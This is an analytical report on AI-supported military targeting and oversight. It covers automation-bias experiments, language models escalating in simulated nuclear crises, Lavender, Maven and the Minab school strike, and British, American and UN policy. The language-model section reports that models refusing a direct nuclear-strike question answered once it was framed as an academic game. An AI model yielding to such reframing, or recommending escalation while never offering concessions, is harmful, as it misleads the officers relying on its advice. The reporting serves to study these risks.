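### What might make people better checkers

Designers most often suggest showing how uncertain the software is and providing explanations for its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to whether a person and the software together beat the better of the two alone. This result averages over many designs, so a particular display might still help. A confidence score can also mislead when the base rate changes, as with the score of 0.98 that meant a 20% chance of a launcher.

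A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations of a machine's advice can increase misplaced trust in it, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in the review made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, as an officer could by checking an image from a second sensor.

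Another possible safeguard is to have people decide before they see the advice. Everyone in the West Point and nine-country experiments did this, so there is no comparison group to show how much it helps, if at all. The error rates of 8% and 18% occurred with this safeguard in place. Deciding first could also make people stick to a wrong answer, since the researchers reminded participants of their first answer before they chose again.

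The safeguard is harder to use in the launcher search, because reviewers know that the software has flagged every vehicle they check. An army could hide which vehicles were flagged by mixing in others that the software had dismissed. Adding one dismissed vehicle for every alarm would raise the checking time from 12 person-hours to about 25, though the reviewers might also find a launcher that the software had missed.

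Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, but their comparison cannot measure its effect. A better test would randomly assign cadets to take a course on how the software fails either before or after completing the same task.

Armies could also measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors. If a supervisor slips 20 pictures of decoys into a day's alarms and a reviewer rejects 18, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Twenty cases are therefore enough to identify someone who approves everything, but too few to rank good reviewers. The planted cases also have to look like real errors, because otherwise reviewers may learn to recognise them and the score will measure that skill instead of attention. An army that plants only crude inflatable launchers won't learn how well its reviewers detect convincing ones.

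### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Checking a language model's advice on what an enemy intends, or what to do next, is much harder than checking the label a system gives an aircraft against the aircraft's picture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, experimental results for one kind may not hold for another. Tests of language models in crises have mostly studied the advice itself, without a person to check it.

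In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

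| Model | Reached the level for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level for a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since superseded all three models, so the percentages describe older products.

News reports focused on a 95% figure, which has two meanings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline, then quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to weapons use. Both can be right, because both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the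 level for tactical use in 20 of the 21. The results for individual models fit both counts.

The second count may still overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon. Payne gives each action a number and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A strategic nuclear threat scores 850. In one game, Claude described such a threat in its written reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use". A side that jumped straight from conventional fighting to a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne has published the full record of the games, so other researchers can check how often that happened.

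The games also encouraged escalation. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might never return, and in others it had a deadline after which it would lose. GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without one. But a test without time pressure would have made the model look much less likely to escalate.

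In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. This may be the most worrying result, because a staff officer who asked such a model for options might never see the one that would end the crisis. Humans did not play the same games, so it is unclear how many of them would have conceded.

### A larger test with a different answer

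A second study appears to contradict the first. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, half of them about crises that could escalate. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and most of them also have successors by now.

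In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because one study counted answers and the other counted games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If models had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, independently of the others, about 47% of such games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, in which each side responded to an opponent that was also escalating, often against a deadline. A one-off question is closer to how a staff officer might consult a model, but a real crisis involves many such questions.

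For someone relying on the advice, inconsistency may matter more than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something non-nuclear at least once, although only the order of the options changed. An officer who asked once would have no way to know this. Asking five times and showing the officer all the answers would be an easy way to reveal the uncertainty, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

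The rate of nuclear threats or strikes also varied with the country the model was advising, averaging 31% of answers across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most eight percentage points.

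The language of the question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse when a planner words the question differently.

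Neither large study compared the models with people. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues that did, using a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. None of these studies shows how an officer would respond to aggressive advice. Testing that would require combining a crisis simulation with an experiment like the one at West Point.

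### What laboratory tasks leave out

Half the cadets finished the survey in 12 minutes or less. Attention during monitoring starts to fail after 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment ended before that kind of fatigue could set in. An officer in the tenth hour of a shift may check less carefully, but we can't estimate how much less from the West Point results.

The adviser in the experiment was also wrong half the time. Real software may be right for days before it makes a serious mistake, which could make the mistake harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that holds in targeting, improving the software will reduce its errors but make reviewers worse at catching those that remain.

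Nobody in the experiment faced consequences for a wrong answer. Cadets received a small amount of course credit for finishing, whatever their score. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy counted the same as the reverse, although in war the first error can kill a friendly pilot and the second can kill the person deciding.

Fear could make people more likely to accept a machine's advice or more likely to reject it. The Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado accepted a wrong one. Both crews thought they were under attack. Making people more anxious in an experiment might therefore increase automation bias, algorithm aversion, or both.

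The experiment also left out the effect of rank, since the cadets answered alone and no superior had told them to trust the AI. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from the user's bias. They suggest laboratory experiments with teams. Researchers could give each team the same software with the same errors but different orders about when to overrule the software, which would show how many wrong approvals come from obedience.

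## What happened when AI-supported targeting was used in war

In war, outsiders seldom know what the software recommended, what the officer saw, or who was inside the targeted building, whereas researchers who run experiments on machine advice know the right answer. Most public evidence about AI in recent wars comes from anonymous soldiers and officials, military statements, and journalists who traced individual strikes.

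### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used two systems to produce targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The Gospel suggested buildings and other structures. Lavender scored people on their apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups, and marked those who scored high enough. The main account of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site that interviewed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. At one point Lavender had marked 37,000 people, a figure Airwars repeats in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

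An officer still had to approve each person. One recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, doing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, 26 officers could approve all 37,000 in one eight-hour day. According to +972, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. That check might catch the mistake if Lavender had marked a woman because she used her husband's phone, but not if it had marked a male police officer because his contacts resembled a militant's.

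The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and concluded that about 90% had links to Hamas, an error rate of about 10%. If the same rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 had no such link. The sample was large enough to give a rough figure, but the result depends on what the checkers accepted as a link. The rate also counts only misidentified people, not the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a correctly identified man at home.

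Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, its AI-equipped targeting unit produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, since a database that combines signs of membership could easily produce a score. But their accounts of the checking cannot both be right, because 20 seconds is too short for an independent examination.

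Later reporting supported parts of the +972 account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The newspaper also reported that the army had quickly exhausted its list of vetted targets and used AI on a large scale to find more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its strikes were lawful. Outsiders have not been able to examine Lavender or the sample behind the 10% figure.

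### Ukraine: Delta

Delta is Ukraine's shared battlefield map. It brings together reports from soldiers and from drones, satellites and other sensors, so an artillery crew can see a vehicle that a drone crew several kilometres away has found. It mainly combines and shares information, although developers have added software that recognises vehicles in drone video. People generally choose the targets and operate the weapons.

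Officials credit Delta with up to 2,000 strikes a day, or one every 43 seconds. "Up to" suggests a peak rather than an average. The figure counts strikes in which Delta played some part, which might only be displaying a position a soldier had typed in. Many Ukrainian strikes use a cheap drone against one vehicle or a few soldiers, so the number is hard to compare with counts of American strikes on buildings.

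The United States also gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven to help identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars describes the results as mixed because snow, dense foliage and decoys reduced the software's performance. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He was describing missed targets, and the official figure for Delta does not show how many strikes hit the wrong target.

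### The American strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets (*US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, The National, 2024). According to Airwars, this was the first time the American military had publicly acknowledged using AI in this way for individual strikes. The published accounts contain little about how staff checked the software's suggestions.

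One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. The American military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025. The family told Airwars that the military had paid them no compensation.

The number of civilians killed that night is less clear. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the military at first admitted killing two but did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. Airwars wrote in 2026 that the military had admitted killing only one after a later review. Most sources said that al-Rawi and a second man, Sattar al-Jughaifi, did not belong to any armed group, but one listed both as martyrs of a militia brigade.

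When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the military has no way of knowing, the investigation's finding is little evidence that AI was not used, because nobody may have recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

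Even if AI selected the car, al-Rawi's death would not show that the software made a mistake. He was a bystander, so the car may have been the intended target and the error may have been in estimating who was near it. Airwars describes the case as apparently the first in which a military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. That is a reasonable inference from the date and Moore's statement, but Central Command has not confirmed it.

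### Iran: Maven in a large air war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association, citing statements by senior officials, reported that American forces used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose how to strike them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions does not show how many of the software's suggestions people rejected. Claude reportedly suggested about as many targets as American forces struck on the first day, but the two lists may have been different.

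Early reports counted about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The two figures can't be compared directly, because several strikes can hit one target. Over 38 days the average was about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Airwars found that forces hit far more sites in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

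A force can strike that many targets at once partly because analysts have stored them in databases beforehand. Before an attack, staff should check that each stored target is still what the file describes. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available for these checks.

The workload would have been heavy even with more notice. If comparing one stored target with recent images and other records takes three hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 3,000 person-hours. A team of 125 analysts would need three eight-hour days.

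The most serious known error of the campaign happened on its first day, at a school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission also examined a strike that day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, which it said killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies launching any strikes on Lamerd.

### The school in Minab

Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Nobody has published a final count of the dead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure as 157. Iranian state media reported 168, and The Intercept (2026) at least 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Bloomberg's investigation.

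Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

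Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September 2026. Its reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, all anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the history they reconstructed:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders had finished walls and entrances separating the school from the base |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image showed bright walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games |
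| 2019 | American intelligence analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| February 2026 | The main database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard |

The reported age of the targeting image is hard to reconcile with this history. According to NDTV, The New York Times found that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures that showed no school. An image that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already visible. Either the image was older than reported, or someone failed to notice what it showed.

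Staff cuts had also removed a separate check. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American forces knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence.

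The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Most accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry do not mention this cause. It could fit with the database error, because a report of a commander would be easier to believe if the file listed the building as a military facility. But it could also mean that staff chose the site for a reason other than the one American officials have given.

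The Trump administration rejected the UN report, and the Pentagon has not published its own. Officials described the Pentagon's investigation as nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. 72news.ru (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported in late November that the government had still not given a cause for the strike. The House and Senate have each drafted provisions to force the report's release.

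### What AI contributed at Minab

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If those staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they showed automation bias.

Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that staff had been relying on a check that the software did not perform, or did not perform well. Palantir may be technically right, but that leaves open whether the company or the military should have made the software's limits clearer to users.

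Reports disagree about whether Maven selected the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, finds nothing to establish that AI independently decided to attack. Maven could have recommended the site simply by repeating the label in the database. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since the military says it uses the system that way, but we cannot tell from a human approval what the person checked.

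To help clarify Maven's part, investigators would need to establish whether the software added the school to the list or only ranked it, what it showed the officer, and whether anyone opened a recent image. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, headlines that blame an "AI kill chain" go further than the evidence.

The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officials had misidentified the building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery. He called Minab a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine, under which analysis only begins with the first image.

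AI may still have made this old kind of mistake more likely. It could have given staff false confidence that a person or a system had checked the file, and it could have helped them prepare more targets than they had time to examine. The political order for a huge opening attack would have caused time pressure even without Maven, so the order's effect is hard to separate from the software's.

A better-connected system might have prevented the strike, because the analysts' warning never reached the people choosing targets. It would be enough for a change recorded in one database to block or flag the target in the other until a person resolved the conflict, and no machine would need to choose targets.

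### More targets, and probably more strikes

The evidence that AI increased the number of targets is fairly strong. Kochavi's figures are official, although he compared a year that included peacetime with a single day of war. The US Army's exercises with Maven and the claims about Lavender and Claude also suggest an increase. However, Airwars overstates Maven's abilities when it treats the army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something the system can already do.

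Finding more targets leads to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was limiting an army's strikes. That was probably the case in Gaza, where the army had reportedly run out of vetted targets while it still had aircraft and bombs. Israel had also loosened its rules on civilian harm, which would have increased the number of strikes even without new software. In Iran, the military already had stored targets and orders for an overwhelming attack. In Ukraine, the supply of drones and shells may matter more than the speed of the mapping software. AI therefore probably increased the number of strikes in Gaza and may have done so in Iran, but nobody has published enough to estimate by how much.

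### Accuracy

Nobody has published a wartime comparison of strikes made with and without AI. The closest evidence is Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars gives a similar figure for desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

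In a set of 100 objects, those overall rates would mean 40 errors by the software and 16 by the analysts. The figures are old, and Maven's models have probably improved since. They also come from software and analysts working separately, whereas analysts in a headquarters work with the software. A team might do better than 84% if the software found objects and analysts labeled them, or worse if the analysts accepted the software's mistakes.

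Recognition tests also don't cover the kind of error that occurred at Minab. The missiles went where officers had aimed them, but an outdated database entry misidentified the building. An army could buy a much better image classifier and still attack a school if nobody ran the classifier on a recent image. Measuring accuracy in war would require investigators to check a random sample of strikes, as with the 20 strikes on supposed launchers described earlier.

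The 10% error rate reported for Lavender does not show whether accuracy changed either, because +972 did not report a comparable rate for the officers who had previously identified militants by hand. If those officers had been wrong 15% of the time, Lavender would have been more accurate per target but could still have led to more wrongful deaths. For example, a 10% error rate across 37,000 targets would mean 3,700 misidentified people, while a 15% rate across 2,000 targets would mean 300.

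### Errors that reviewers caught

There is very little evidence of how many errors human reviewers caught, partly because a cancelled strike leaves nothing for journalists to find. If a reviewer stopped an attack on a clinic, nobody outside the headquarters might hear about it. Public reports therefore probably make human review look worse than it is.

Kochavi said the military attacked half of the 100 targets its unit produced in a day. People may have rejected some of the other 50 as mistakes, but the military may also have lacked the time, bombs or interest to attack them. Cooper's assurance and Petraeus's belief are about who made the decision, and neither includes an example of a reviewer correcting the software.

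The evidence of failure is more specific. The Lavender reviewer said that his checks added nothing. Seven years before the strike at Minab, people looking at the site noticed that it had changed, but they worked outside the review that approved the target. This is some evidence that a careful person with the right image can catch such an error, but it doesn't show that the people who approve strikes have the image or the time.

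Armies could answer the question by recording what the software suggested for each strike, what the reviewer changed and what investigators found afterwards. Central Command could not do this for the strike that killed al-Rawi. Yet Airwars reports that by 2025 the American mapping agency that runs part of Maven had a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Including that label in the record of each strike should not be technically difficult.

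## Law, policy and the dispute over replacing the human decider

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack. States wrote the law of war for people who fight with tools, and they now disagree about how much of an attack those people may delegate to a machine. In 2026, British officials, the Pentagon and the members of a UN weapons convention considered this question but did not settle it.

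### What the law asks of people

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on human beings. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully and places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Britain has ratified the protocol, and the United States has not, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

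Lawyers broadly agree that some person has to answer for every attack, because a computer program cannot owe a duty or stand trial. In their view, that person may use machines to search, label, rank and calculate, and may use a weapon that picks its own target within set limits, as automatic naval guns have done for decades. A commander who switches on such a gun has to be satisfied that it can distinguish missiles from airliners in that place and at that time.

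Interpretations of the law differ on what counts as one attack. Suppose an officer launches ten loitering munitions at 8 a.m. to destroy any missile launchers they find in a valley before 2 p.m. On a broad reading, this is a single attack, and the officer had to judge the expected civilian harm for the whole valley at 8 a.m. On a narrow reading, each strike is a separate attack. If a market opens beside the road and a munition strikes there at 1.30 p.m., nobody has weighed the expected harm from that attack. The broad reading permits far more autonomy, but it reduces the officer's judgement of harm to little more than a guess about who might be in the valley over six hours.

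Lawyers also disagree about whether a person can make the proportionality judgement in advance. Some argue that weighing deaths against military advantage requires a person to judge the particular case. Others reply that a commander can do this beforehand by setting limits on where the weapon may fire and how much harm is acceptable. The Pentagon's law of war manual says legal duties bind people and not weapons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. This answers the objection that machines cannot understand law, but it means the user must be able to predict what the weapon will do.

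Prediction is hardest when the target is a person. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, that a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds. Recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context. The officer who launched the munitions five hours earlier cannot see that gesture. A gunner cannot see it either, but his shell lands 80 seconds after he fires.

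Parties to the protocol must also check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This works well for a shell that never changes, but retraining a classifier can change how a weapon behaves without altering its hardware, and it is unclear how big a change should trigger a new review. Decision-support software may not count as a weapon at all, so an army could thoroughly review its rockets without applying the same review to the software that proposed the target.

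### What British policy promises

British policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The best-known statements differ in what they call for and in their authority.

| Text | Role it gives to people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence policy on AI (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | How much involvement, when, and by whom |
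| JSP 936, the ministry's internal rules on dependable AI (2024) | Clear human responsibility for each AI system | Whether a person must approve each attack |
| Digital Targeting Web catalogue for industry (2026) | "Humans need to remain in the loop" | Whether those humans make the decisions |
| Planning slide quoted by Tollast and colleagues (2026) | "Automation by default, human by exception" | Who defines the exceptions |

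"Context-appropriate human involvement" could mean an officer who checks each target, a supervisor with a stop button, or an engineer who set the weapon's limits a year earlier. The ministry decides which of these suits the context. JSP 936 applies the 2022 policy's ethical principles to individual projects, so officials have to establish who is responsible for a system and what its risks are. This is useful, but an army could meet the requirement with a weapon that chose its own targets, as long as somebody was responsible for it.

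In the catalogue's section on human-machine teaming, the UK government wrote that humans should stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist and the machine decides. The government probably meant the reverse, because the scenario below that sentence has software making recommendations and human operators validating them. But companies use the catalogue to design products, and they could take the sentence literally, especially since another of the catalogue's principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The catalogue could have removed the doubt by stating that software may recommend but a named officer decides.

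Even on the more charitable reading, validating involves less than deciding. In the scenario, operators ensure that the AI's output complies with the rules of engagement. An officer can confirm that an attack on a launcher breaks no rule without considering whether the attack is wise.

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were reconsidering whether people should always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Vesti.ru, a Russian state outlet, attributes the remark to Al Carns, then armed forces minister, and also reports him as saying that he wants people involved but that it should always be possible to take them out of the loop. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying The Guardian, gives a similar version.

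Carns's position may not conflict with the formal policy. A minister who thinks a machine should choose the target in an exceptional situation can call that level of human involvement appropriate to the context. The policy therefore does very little to prevent the change that officials were discussing.

A House of Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution" on autonomous weapons. The government replied that caution was already built into its whole approach, Computer Weekly reported. Outsiders have few ways to check this. The ministry's ethics panel of outside experts can only advise. In October 2026, Overton criticised secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards in *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. The following month, in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), Overton criticised the ministry's failure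 to record civilian harm. Overton is a campaigner, but this failure matters even to supporters of the technology, because the ministry cannot show that its caution works without such records.

British plans also conflict over delay. Tollast and colleagues doubted that legal and ethical checks could speed up operations, a requirement in one planning slide. Such checks work by delaying or cancelling the wrong strike, so officials have to say whether speed or the check takes priority when a legal adviser needs ten more minutes. None of the four texts in the table specifies this.

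### What American policy allows

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase about as flexible as the British one, but it does not require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgement by approving each shot or by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

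The directive has practical force because it requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems do not select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

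In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

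The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This response can be consistent with the doctrine because it describes current practice rather than the possible future the doctrine covers. It also leaves the Pentagon to determine which decisions are critical.

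In June, President Trump ordered the military to accelerate its use of artificial intelligence (Weaver, 2026). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed in September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. The proposed American budget for 2027 nevertheless includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Vesti.bg, which also reports that retired general David Petraeus said the United States has no doctrine for autonomous formations.

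### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is about who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use". When talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk in March 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

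Hegseth had relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. She held that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" further changes that would stop Claude from performing national-security work, according to AP's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*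 (2026).

The court's reasoning applies to other developers too, because every developer trains its models to refuse something. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that is sympathetic to Anthropic, adds that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

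On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force while the court considers the request.

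The two sides describe the limits differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits would be far broader than the two refusals. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which carried his remarks, also noted that American forces had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war. That use is hard to reconcile with a total ban on battlefield uses, unless the terms differed between contracts or the forces went beyond them. Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

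The Pentagon can argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces fight, and that a commander cannot rely on software that may refuse a lawful task. The company's supporters can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons while lawyers disagree about what the law requires, and that a company may choose what it sells. Neither ruling settles whether a model may choose targets. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

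### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating binding rules to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The opponents consider existing humanitarian law sufficient, and any one of them could block the proposal because the convention works by consensus.

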